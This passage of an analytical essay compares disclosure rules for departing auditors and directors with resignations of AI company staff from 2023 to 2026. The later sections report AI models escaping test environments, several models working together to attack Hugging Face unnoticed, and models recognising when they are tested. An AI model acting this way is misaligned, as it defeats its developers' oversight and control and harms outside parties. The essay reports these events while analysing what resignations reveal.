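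The low rate does not prove that companies are hiding disputes, because most directors leave for ordinary reasons such as age. Eckstein and Granov reply that few people give up a well-paid, prestigious seat for purely personal reasons before retirement age. A rough calculation suggests how many disputes may go unreported. About 30 percent of the director departures that Fahlenbrach and colleagues studied were surprises. If one in ten of those directors was alarmed, as in the earlier hypothetical, about 3 percent of all departures involved alarm. That is roughly ten times the share of people in Eckstein and Granov's sample whose disagreement became public.

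Investors learned little even from the disputes that companies disclosed. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the Williams resignations the day before the company filed its notice. PG&E's directors left after the governor had publicly demanded a new board. Bio-Rad mentioned disagreements in general terms, and its four directors did not use their right to add a letter.

The Williams resignations may still have been influential. The share price fell almost 6 percent in a week, the company brought in more independent directors, and the price rose by nearly half over the following months. But a multibillion-dollar takeover of Williams also collapsed in the week of the resignations, which could account for much of the fall.

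Eckstein and Granov think that Meta and Tesla kept quiet about disputes. In 2022 Meta announced that Peter Thiel, an early investor, would not stand for re-election to its board. Later reports said he had told the board that Meta was spending too much effort on virtual reality and neglecting its social networks. The test under Item 5.02 is whether a disagreement caused the departure, and these reports show only that there was a disagreement. News stories at the time said Thiel was leaving to support candidates allied with Donald Trump, and both explanations could be true.

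Dave Morton resigned as Tesla's chief accounting officer in 2018 after less than a month. The company's notice did not mention a disagreement, and Morton raised no concerns even in his exit interview. Reporters later learned that he had felt ignored when he warned about the finances of Elon Musk's plan to take the company private. Eckstein and Granov call Tesla's disclosure improper, but the form did not require the company to explain why an officer left, so the case is better evidence of a gap in the rule than of a breach.

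Companies also describe departures inconsistently. About 59 percent of those in the sample used at least three expressions, such as "resign", "retire" and "not stand for re-election". Eckstein and Granov see this as a way to soften bad news, though some of the variety must reflect real differences between a retirement and a resignation. It is more telling that companies described new directors' qualifications at some length but usually gave departures one or two sentences.

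### Stated reasons and later trouble

Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Do independent directors tell the truth, the whole truth*, found that independent directors were more likely to resign when their company was about to perform badly and when they had more of a reputation to lose. The directors tended to give harmless reasons that nobody could check, but the poor results that followed suggest these reasons were not always accurate. Share prices fell on news of the resignations, but not by enough to reflect those results, probably because the reasons sounded innocent.

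In an earlier version of their research, Bar-Hava and colleagues reported that departures explained by vague or unverifiable reasons, or not explained at all, were associated with poor company results both before and after the departure. Analysts also lowered their profit forecasts after such departures. Investors reacted less when the company was doing well or when they already had plenty of information about it.

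These are averages, so they can't show that a particular director lied. Someone who resigns "to spend more time on other commitments" may really have other commitments, and may have chosen to drop this board because it was the most troublesome. The stated reason is then true but leaves out what matters to investors. Fahlenbrach and colleagues also found that hardly any of the surprise leavers whose announcements they examined cited a disagreement.

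The reasons that companies give for dismissing auditors seem to be no better as warnings. *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows* (Roddel, 2021) summarises Jeffrey Burks and Jennifer Sustersic Stevens's study of some 1,400 dismissals. Companies that disclosed a disagreement with the auditor, or another concern the auditor had raised, were no more likely than the others to restate their accounts later. The date of the dismissal was a better guide, as a dismissal after the second quarter of the financial year raised the chance of a restatement by roughly 40 percent.

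If 10 percent of companies would otherwise restate, a 40 percent rise brings that to 14 percent and multiplies the odds by about 1.5. This evidence is useful but far from conclusive. In the 2017 version, Burks and Stevens reported that a late dismissal doubled the odds of a restatement over the next two years and quadrupled the odds of a serious weakness in internal controls.

Companies were also no more likely to disclose a dispute when they dismissed the auditor late in the year. Late dismissals more often come before a restatement, so one would expect more disputes before them. Burks thinks companies disclose auditors' concerns so rarely and inconsistently that the disclosures have lost any predictive power.

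An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose 1,000 companies dismiss their auditors, 200 of them after a serious dispute. Of those 200, 20 percent later restate their accounts, compared with 8 percent of the other 800. If every company discloses its disputes, investors can tell the two groups apart. If only 10 of the 200 disclose them, investors can expect two of those 10 to restate, compared with about one in any 10 of the silent companies. A researcher could not distinguish the two rates with so few cases. Investors would also learn almost nothing from a company's silence, because the risk is 10.3 percent among the silent companies and 10.4 percent among all 1,000.

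A disclosed dispute may therefore still be a bad sign, even though disclosures as a whole don't predict restatements. Companies that comply also look worse than companies that had the same dispute and didn't disclose it.

Most Hong Kong companies whose auditors resign late cite a disagreement over fees. IFEC's *Implications of late auditor resignations*, a guide for investors, covers companies with a December year end whose auditors resigned between the start of December and mid-March. In the 2022–23 season, 39 of the 51 companies cited a fee disagreement and six cited unresolved audit issues. A year earlier, 64 of 75 cited fees and six cited audit issues.

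IFEC advises investors to ask whether the fee is just a convenient reason, but it could also be an accurate one. An auditor that finds disorderly records might ask for more money to cover the extra hours of checking, then resign when the company refuses. The disorderly records would then be the cause of a real disagreement about the fee. IFEC is also suspicious of the two companies that said they were rotating auditors as good governance, since a planned rotation normally happens after the annual audit is finished.

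### Why companies and leavers keep quiet

A company that discloses a dispute risks a fall in its share price, a shareholder lawsuit and questions from the SEC. The company writes the notice itself, and the rule requires only a brief description of what it believes happened. Eckstein and Granov criticise the SEC for not specifying which circumstances a company must disclose.

Lawyers also help to standardise the wording. *Director Resignations* (2005), a post on a blog for corporate lawyers, reviewed early notices under the new Item 5.02 and found about ten that admitted a disagreement. One, from the for-profit chain Corinthian Colleges, included a four-page letter listing the problems the director had seen. The post urged companies not to hide real disagreements, but it recommended training directors to write resignation letters that give a reason and state that there was no disagreement,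 because a letter without a reason makes investors wonder. If directors follow such advice, those who leave worried and those who leave content may write similar letters.

Directors have legal reasons to be cautious about explaining why they resign. In the *Puda Coal* and *Fuqi* cases of 2013, a court in Delaware, where many US companies are incorporated, suggested that independent directors might breach their duty to shareholders by resigning from a company in trouble. Directors who leave quietly may face that risk too, but a detailed resignation letter is also written evidence that the director knew about the trouble, which a shareholder's lawyer could use in court.

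Disclosed disagreements seem rarer in the study of the years after 2013 than in studies of earlier years. This is weak evidence that the two cases caused the change, because the later study covers only very large companies and the earlier ones cover other groups.

A director who protests may also struggle to find another board seat, as Eckstein and Granov argue, and may not want to expose friends on the board to an investigation. Many directors own shares in the company, so a public complaint reduces their wealth at least for a while. Bar-Hava and colleagues add that some want to keep doing business with the company. An officer who leaves may have signed a non-disparagement agreement in return for severance pay, in which case the company partly paid for the friendly statement in the press release.

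Weak enforcement makes silence safer for companies. In their summary of the research, Eckstein and Granov report that the SEC usually punishes a misleading departure notice only as part of a larger case, or imposes a minor penalty. They also cite a study by Carter and Soo, which found that companies missed the deadline for more than a quarter of 5,736 Form 8-K notices from 1993 and tended to delay bad news such as directors' resignations.

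Eckstein and Granov recommend requiring companies to state explicitly whether a disagreement caused a departure, give the reason, and disclose what they are paying the person who leaves. They also want heavier penalties, and legal protection for directors who protest in good faith. They point out that companies can discourage malicious protests by suing for defamation. Such suits could easily discourage honest directors too, because a company with expensive lawyers can threaten to sue whether or not the complaint is true.

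Burks and Stevens doubt that rewording the auditor rules would achieve much, since the SEC has already changed them several times without making companies more forthcoming. They suggest that regulators ask individual companies why they dismissed their auditor. The SEC did so at least once, in 2010, when it asked Blue Wave Group. The company replied that its auditor had exaggerated its expertise, had been hard to work with and had assigned it a contact who was still a student. The company said it had put up with this for longer than it wanted because its annual report was due. The reply gives far more detail than a standard notice, though it gives only the company's side.

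### Disclosures that do inform investors

In American research on auditors, investors reacted badly to reportable events both before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Investors evidently take specific statements seriously, such as that an auditor no longer trusts the managers. Such a statement is credible because a company has little reason to invent it about itself.

British companies' share prices fell on the date of their auditors' resignation letters even though very few of the letters reported a problem, so investors must have been reacting to the resignation itself or to other news at the time. A rule requiring companies to announce departures promptly can therefore be useful even if the explanations are worthless. Outsiders can compare the departure date with the company's financial year, see how long it takes to find a successor, and notice when several people leave at once.

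Prompt notices also help researchers, who otherwise have to estimate when a director left, as Fahlenbrach and colleagues did for most of the period they studied. Without reliable dates and a full count of departures, they can't estimate how often trouble follows.

### Stricter rules in Israel, India and banking

A regulator can insist that a company publish a fuller resignation notice. On 15 March 2026 the Israeli discount retailer Max Stock (2026) announced that a director, Erez Nahum, had resigned. The Israel Securities Authority considered that the company had to disclose the circumstances, and two days later the company published his reasons.

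Nahum said that the chairwoman had improperly kept him out of a board meeting in January, which made the decisions taken there invalid. He also said that Max Stock had given him only some of the documents he later requested. The company replied that nobody had prevented him from attending. It said that its board had investigated his claims with legal advice, at a meeting without him or the chairwoman, and had judged them false. It attributed his requests for documents to a private dispute between him, the chairwoman and the investment funds she worked for.

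Investors still could not tell who was right, but they had specific claims to check. A record of the January meeting would show whether Nahum attended, and his written requests would show what he asked for. Investors also knew about the private dispute, which may have given him a motive to exaggerate and the chairwoman a motive to exclude him. They would have known none of this if the rule had required only the fact and date of his departure. But one case cannot show how often the Israeli regulator intervenes or whether directors there speak more freely as a result.

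Since 2019, India's securities regulator has required listed companies to publish an independent director's detailed reasons for resigning within seven days of the resignation. Since January 2022, companies have also had to publish the resignation letter. The director must confirm that there are no other material reasons. This confirmation resembles Milgrom's condition for silence to be informative, which is that buyers can verify a seller's claim to have reported everything. Investors can't verify the director's confirmation when they read it. But if another material reason later emerges, the director has made a false statement, whereas an American director who gave no reason has not.

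When an Indian company's auditor resigns, the company must also publish the auditor's detailed reasons within 24 hours of receiving them. The regulator limits how abruptly an auditor can leave. For example, an auditor who resigns more than 45 days after a quarter ends must normally report on the accounts for that quarter and the next one before leaving. This gives shareholders a professional opinion on the most recent figures, which an explanation of the resignation can't replace, but an auditor who distrusts the managers has to keep working with them for a while.

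Banking supervisors take another approach to the chief risk officer, the executive who measures a bank's exposure to losses and can object when it takes too much risk. In its 2015 principles of corporate governance for banks, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, recommended that the board or its risk committee approve any dismissal of this officer. It also recommended that the bank announce the dismissal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor.

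| Rule | What the public learns | Who gives the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| US auditors | Whether the auditor resigned, any disagreements and any reportable events | The company, with a letter from the auditor |
| US directors | The departure, and the circumstances if a disagreement caused it | The company, with a letter from the director if they wish |
| US senior officers | The departure and its date | Nobody has to |
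| UK auditors | Matters that shareholders or creditors should know about | The auditor |
| Indian independent directors | The resignation letter, the reasons and a confirmation that there are no others | The director |
| Indian auditors | The auditor's detailed reasons | The auditor |
| Banks' chief risk officers (Basel guidance) | The removal | The bank, in private to its supervisor |

The Basel approach avoids some of the pressures that make public explanations so bland. A bank can tell its supervisor about a dispute over risky loans without alarming depositors, and the supervisor, unlike shareholders, can demand documents or question the former officer. But the public has to trust the supervisor to act on what it learns.

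The guidance has two weaknesses. National authorities have to put it into effect, so its force varies from country to country. It also applies only when a bank removes the officer, so a bank could avoid the announcement by making the job unpleasant enough that the officer resigns.

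## What AI company departures from 2023 to 2026 said, cost and led to

AI developers face no rule of this kind when safety staff leave. Outsiders have had to rely on former employees' own posts and on news reports. They have also had to judge what each person could see, what they gave up and whether anyone else could confirm the complaint.

### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make today's AI possible, left Google in May 2023 after ten years. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he wanted to speak freely about the risks and no longer believed general AI was decades away. Hinton has put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. He didn't accuse Google of anything, and said it had acted very responsibly. Google's chief scientist replied that the company remained committed to a responsible approach.

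Hinton probably gave up little by leaving. He was 75, and had sold a company to Google for $44 million a decade earlier. People listened to him because of his scientific record, and his reasons came mostly from research that other experts could read. Many of them agreed with him, and before the end of the month, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton's departure drew attention to an expert opinion, but outsiders learned almost nothing from it about what was happening inside Google.

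### Two complaints about OpenAI that others confirmed

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, his public complaint gave outsiders a claim to check. He had jointly led the team that OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Within days of Leike's post, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never provided that share.

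Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month, so his exit alone was a fairly weak signal. His complaint about computing power was better evidence because it concerned a specific promise that other people also said OpenAI had broken.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, ran the team with Leike and resigned the same week. Lichtenberg links his exit to disputes over how much priority to give safety, but Sutskever's farewell message expressed confidence that OpenAI would build AI safely. This was nearly the opposite of Leike's public statement, although both men knew the team from almost the same position.

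The same month, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Anyone who signed also promised not to reveal that the agreement existed, so they couldn't explain their silence. Employees who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign. He had left in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability. The New York Times reported that his shares were worth about $1.7 million, and he has said they made up around 85 percent of his family's wealth.

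Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents that contained the threat, some with Altman's signature. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

Kokotajlo kept his equity, but that doesn't weaken the signal, because he expected to lose most of what his family owned when he refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. He refused so that he would be free to speak. Someone with no complaint could have resigned, signed and kept the money, so his refusal distinguished him from contented leavers much more clearly than his resignation did. The agreements also make it hard to interpret the silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024.

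Kokotajlo also told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in India without the required approval of a safety board that the two companies shared. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used the model, then investigated and confirmed that they had.

Leike and Kokotajlo were therefore right about some things that outsiders could not have known. But the confirmed facts are a missed promise, a harsh contract and a skipped approval, and outsiders still have to judge how much more dangerous these made OpenAI's models. Two years later, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, which seemed to support Leike's criticism of the company's safety culture, but models from Anthropic, where he was by then working, had done the same.

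### Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig, February 2026

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic on 9 February 2026. He had led its Safeguards Research Team, which studied defences against misuse, so he was well placed to know about weaknesses in them. In a public letter quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, he wrote that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that staff constantly faced pressure "to set aside what matters most".

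Sharma named no decision, product or manager. Anthropic told CNN it was grateful for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety. He planned to study poetry, so he was evidently not leaving for a better-paid job at a rival.

Later that month, Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* calls the pledge a core safety commitment. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would let less cautious rivals dominate the industry, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

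Sharma may have had this change in mind. If he had warned in his letter that Anthropic was about to abandon its pledge, he would have been proved right within weeks. Readers could conclude that something at Anthropic troubled an experienced safety researcher, but his warning was too vague to test, because it would have fitted a rushed launch or a quarrel over military contracts just as well.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week, on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in a New York Times essay. She feared that advertising based on what people tell the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules but doubted that later ones would, because the company would come to depend on the income. OpenAI has said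 that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that it keeps conversations private from advertisers.

Hitzig objected to a public decision, so outsiders could confirm it had happened. Her forecast is testable in principle, since a researcher could compare later advertisements with the rules OpenAI originally published. But she set no date, and showing that money motivated any change would require internal company documents.

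### Exits with no safety warning

xAI co-founders Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, whose friendly farewells clashed with Elon Musk's account of their exit, left the same week as Sharma. Their departures meant that half of the company's twelve founders had left. Neither man cited safety. Ba wrote that AI systems able to improve themselves would probably be running within a year. A similar prospect alarms many people who resign over safety, but Ba sounded excited about it. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, had bought xAI a week earlier, so this may simply have been a natural time to leave.

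xAI had safety problems that Wu and Ba could have mentioned. In January its chatbot, Grok, had produced sexualised images of real people, and regulators in several countries were investigating. The Verge quoted a former employee who described safety at xAI as "a dead org". Wu and Ba may have said nothing about safety because they disagreed with that person, didn't think it was their business, or didn't want a fight with Musk. An outsider who read only the founders' farewells would not have learned about these problems.

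The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy, the month before. She had criticised a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotic material. OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called absolutely false. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any concern she had raised.

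An outsider has no good way to decide between these accounts. Counting only resignations misses such cases, as it does with auditors. But not every dismissal of a critic is a punishment, because critics can also break the rules.

### What Jacob Coxon alleged

On the evening of Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. His post's identification number, which encodes the time of posting, corresponds to 8.04 that evening in New York, or 00.04 on 9 September in UTC. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) also dates the announcement to "late Tuesday". Hiscott and Hendrycks give the date as 9 September, probably because of the time difference, and Nolan mistakenly gives it as Monday.

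Coxon was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, nearly all of it at OpenAI. His job was to make models more capable rather than to test them for danger, though ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) calls him a former safety researcher.

In his posts, he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly by racing towards AI that improves itself. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to build such AI first because nobody else would be as careful. He claimed that the people building AI really believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives said so more openly in private than to the press. He also predicted that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources.

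He thought the safety work at both companies was no match for the pressure to compete, and that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems. He did not allege that the safety work was fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, and Gizmodo noted that he did not claim to be exposing secrets. The day after the announcement, he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he worried that it would later, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners".

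These admissions make Coxon more believable, since someone who wanted to damage Anthropic could have hinted at worse. They also limit what an outsider can learn from him. Kokotajlo had reported a test that broke the rules, whereas Coxon described a mood and made a forecast. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon also didn't tell readers what to do, although Coxon did urge other researchers to consider demanding different conditions.

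### What Coxon gave up

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees receive no shares until they have worked there for six. He therefore gave up all his shares in a company preparing to go public at a valuation of nearly $2 trillion. Outsiders can't calculate his loss because they don't know how many shares he would have received.

Coxon left two months before he would have received the first of his shares, and that timing is more revealing than the amount he gave up. Someone who was tired of the job or wanted a change of career would have had good reason to wait. Coxon left the industry, so no rival had offered to make up for the loss. He became famous, but he could hardly have counted on that, since Sharma's letter had drawn only about 1 million views.

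Some critics suspect that warnings of extinction serve to advertise how powerful AI is, as Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Coxon replied to this suspicion by pointing out that he could no longer gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He kept his shares in OpenAI, however, so he would still gain if his warnings made investors more excited about the whole industry. That seems an unlikely motive for someone who had just accused OpenAI of irresponsibility and invited its researchers to reconsider their work. Overall, there is good evidence that Coxon meant what he wrote.

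### The colleagues who agreed and stayed

Three Anthropic researchers publicly supported Coxon while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment research, wrote that Coxon was right about what people there believed. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and was "not clearly on track" to have one. The Straits Times reported that he considered the risk from current models low.

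Samuel Marks, who also leads a safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. He explained that researchers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but have no reliable way to align them. Joe Benton, a third safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg.

Outsiders learned more from Hubinger's remark about the missing plan than from anything in the resignation. He leads the research that would have to produce such a plan, so he is unlikely to be mistaken about whether one exists. The admission was also awkward for his employer, which was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Coxon, who had been a pretraining researcher for four months, could not have said the same thing with as much authority.

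Hubinger confirmed what staff believed, but he did not endorse Coxon's charge that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly, and "trying its best" sounds like a polite disagreement. The three researchers and Coxon also presumably saw much the same internal results, so an outsider shouldn't count them as four independent discoveries of a danger.

Hubinger stayed in his job despite giving such a frightening estimate. He apparently accepted the argument that a careful company has to stay in the race, which Coxon apparently rejected. An outsider who wants to know how dangerous the technology is could ask both of them. Coxon's resignation mostly adds information about whether Coxon thought it was right to keep working on the technology.

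### Testing the claims

Some of what Coxon and Hubinger wrote can be tested, so *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) is too sweeping in calling the warnings vague and impossible to validate.

| Claim | How to test it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI staff believe their work could kill everyone (Coxon) | Ask the staff | Three colleagues at Anthropic confirmed it |
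| Models often know when someone is testing them (Coxon) | Examine models' written reasoning during tests | Outsiders can check this only for models they can use |
| Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence (Hubinger) | Ask Anthropic to publish one | An admission by the head of the research |
| Events could slip beyond human control by the end of 2027 (Coxon) | Wait, after agreeing what would count | Untested |
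| AI has a chance of more than 10 percent of killing everyone within a decade (Hubinger) | Waiting gives only weak evidence | Untested |
| Neither company is acting responsibly (Coxon) | Needs an agreed standard of responsibility | Too vague to test |

Coxon made his prediction about 2027 to the Wall Street Journal, and Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* repeats it. Warnings about AI as a whole rarely include a date. But he said only that events "could" slip beyond effective control, so he will not be clearly wrong if nothing happens.

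Probabilities such as Hubinger's or Hinton's are hard to refute for a different reason. Humanity has a 90 percent chance of still being here in 2036 if the chance of extinction within a decade is 10 percent, and a 99 percent chance if it is 1 percent. An observer who began by finding the two estimates equally plausible would therefore still give the higher one a probability of 48 percent after ten safe years (0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99)).

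The confirmed claim, about what AI staff believe, was also not very new. In the 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher already saw a 10 percent chance of humans losing control of advanced AI, causing extinction or something similarly severe. Readers who knew of that survey, or of the one-sentence statement that company heads signed in 2023, had little reason to revise their estimates after reading Coxon's posts, though those who had assumed the company heads were exaggerating had somewhat more reason to do so.

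### Why these posts spread when earlier ones had not

Coxon's announcement had more than 150 million views by the afternoon of 10 September, according to Forlini. That was about 25 times the 6.1 million views of Leike's announcement and about 150 times the views of Sharma's. These counts can include several views by the same person. Within a week, TIME had made the industry's alarm its cover story, *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026).

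The quality of the evidence can't explain the difference. Leike, unlike Coxon, had run a safety team. Kokotajlo had risked more, as far as anyone can tell, and had made claims that others could check. Lichtenberg observes that more senior and better-known people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023.

Lichtenberg thinks the public mood had changed. When Hinton left, ChatGPT was five months old and people mostly regarded AI with wonder. Majority opposition to data centres appeared only in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma left. A recent survey found that 64 percent of Americans opposed building them rapidly and 77 percent worried about their effect on electricity prices. People who already resented the industry would have been more willing to share a post attacking it, although most of their complaints were not about extinction.

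Chance may have played a part too. Lichtenberg describes research on "information cascades", in which people copy what others visibly believe instead of relying on their own judgement. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. If a few large accounts or X's ranking software promote a post early, it can reach a huge audience while a nearly identical post reaches hardly anyone.

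It is also unclear whether the posts changed what people believe. In October 2025, eleven months before Coxon resigned, 53 percent of 1,770 American adults surveyed by YouGov said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63 percent thought people were likely to lose control of it, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Coxon may have done more to make an existing fear urgent than to persuade the public. A poll taken after the posts would have to show clearly higher figures before he could be credited with changing people's minds.

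### What Congress did

Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within three days. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Republican representative Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session on AI. In Britain, a former Treasury minister proposed an international treaty on superintelligence.

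These people were clearly reacting to the warnings from Anthropic's staff, but it is much less clear that the warnings led to new laws or even new proposals. Ted Lieu, a House Democrat, used the moment to promote his existing bill to require developers to build a "kill switch" into AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders had been calling for AI regulation before Coxon resigned, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's first report on the resignation mentions that Sanders had recently proposed a ban on superintelligent models.

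The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the debate onto the same bill. But the article appeared four days after he resigned, which is very little time to negotiate a new bill, and it says the resignation "reignited" an existing effort. He may have had more influence on a proposal for a special House and Senate committee on AI, though Lieu had already been making the case for it privately to his party's leaders.

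The people with the most power over legislation were the least moved. Republican leaders controlled both chambers and gave no sign of treating the matter as urgent, Solender found, and the House had only four working days left before the November elections. According to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026), President Trump largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering. His position seems not to have changed, since he had told reporters just before the resignation that staying ahead of China was what mattered.

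One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Coxon's sacrifice did not make his claim believable to this lawmaker, which is a reasonable response to a claim one considers very improbable. But the same lawmaker supported a special committee on AI because it would save other members' staff from having to learn the subject. A warning can therefore help a proposal advance without persuading the people who vote for it.

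Many Democrats promised to act in 2027 if they won a majority. They won both houses in November and will take control in January. AI had become an issue in those elections partly because of jobs and electricity bills, so even a law passed next year would be hard to attribute to a resignation.

Coxon's resignation had its clearest but smallest effect in New York City. *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that he was due to testify to the City Council on 5 October about a package of AI bills, at the request of the council's speaker, Julie Menin. The council is unlikely to have invited an unknown pretraining researcher who had kept his job, but it was already considering the bills.

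### The summer incidents and the calls for a slowdown

*‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately comment on Coxon's resignation. Within days, the heads of the largest AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the call in September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it. The order of events suggests that the resignation did not cause them to do so.

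| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic announce, about a week apart, that their models have broken out of test environments |
| July | Protests against data centres take place across the United States |
| Late July | More than 1,000 AI company employees, including Amodei, ask the US government to support a coordinated slowdown |
| August | OpenAI halts training of its latest models for two weeks |
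| 6 or 7 September | OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, publicly favours slowing down |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| By 15 September | The heads of the leading AI companies call for a slowdown |

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that in the July incidents, several OpenAI models worked together to escape a secure test environment and attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without their developers noticing. AI systems from Anthropic and Meta also reached the internet without permission. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* described the escapes, the staff letter and the protests weeks before Coxon became publicly known.

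Amodei had signed a request for a slowdown about six weeks before Coxon resigned, and OpenAI had already stopped and restarted its training. Pachocki had gone further than the staff letter. According to Nolan, he favoured both voluntary restraint and binding rules to make every company move at a more considered pace. The resignation can't have caused any of these steps. It may have encouraged the chief executives to speak sooner or more bluntly, since they now had a large audience and a public accusation to answer, but they were already moving towards supporting a slowdown.

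The incidents don't fully explain the reaction in Congress either. They had been public for well over a month before Coxon's posts without provoking it, and Pachocki's warning, only a day or two before the posts, didn't provoke it. It seems most likely that the incidents made people receptive and the resignation gave them a person and a sentence to react to, though one case can't settle this. If the models had stayed inside their test environments, Coxon's posts might have had no more effect than Sharma's.

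Coxon told Axios that the incidents were a sign of the danger, as was the growing difficulty of monitoring models that know about the tests. His resignation was less informative because it was partly a reaction to public news. An outsider who had already raised their estimate of the danger in July because of the incidents should not raise it again in September for the same reason.

David Robinson, whose resignation from OpenAI became public less than a month after Coxon's, knew far more than Coxon about how carefully a developer checks its models. OpenAI replied to him that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to, and the halt in August gives this some support. But OpenAI stopped after its models had attacked another company, which is arguably the kind of trial and error that Robinson wanted to end. To judge between them, outsiders would need to know how often OpenAI had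 delayed a model before anything went wrong, and Robinson's former team is much better placed to answer that than the public.

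## How far the evidence on auditors and directors carries over to AI companies

Like auditors and independent directors, safety-critical staff see evidence that outsiders cannot. But they differ from both groups in most of the things that affect when people quit and what they say about it.

| | Auditors | Independent directors | Safety-critical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | The records behind the accounts | Board papers across the whole company, in less depth | Daily work with models, often on one part of the problem |
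| Duty to report on leaving | A statement of reasons in the UK, a letter about the company's notice in the US | Optional letter in the US, reasons required in India | None |
| Personal liability | Shareholders can sue the firm | Shareholders can sue the director | Little for the company's conduct, more for breaking a confidentiality agreement |
| Reputation at stake | The firm's name with every client | Other board seats | Standing with researchers and future employers |
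| Pay forfeited | One client's fee | A director's fee | Salary and unvested shares |
| Other work | Many other clients | Harder to find after a protest | Easy to find, often at a rival |

The difference in legal liability matters most for quiet departures. A worried director has a selfish reason to leave quietly before shareholders sue, whereas a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous runs little legal risk by staying and more by speaking out. Alarm therefore probably explains a smaller share of quiet exits from AI companies than from boards, unless conscience pushes researchers to leave as strongly as fear of lawsuits pushes directors.

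Researchers usually give up more money by resigning than directors do. Anthropic's staff cost it more than $100,000 per person per month (Hale 2026, *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*). But leavers don't lose everything. Sacra, an investment research site, describes a share sale in February 2026 that was open to former as well as current employees. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November, staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day (Dina 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). A long-serving researcher who has already sold shares may mind losing the rest less than a newcomer would, which would make their resignation a weaker signal even though they probably know more.

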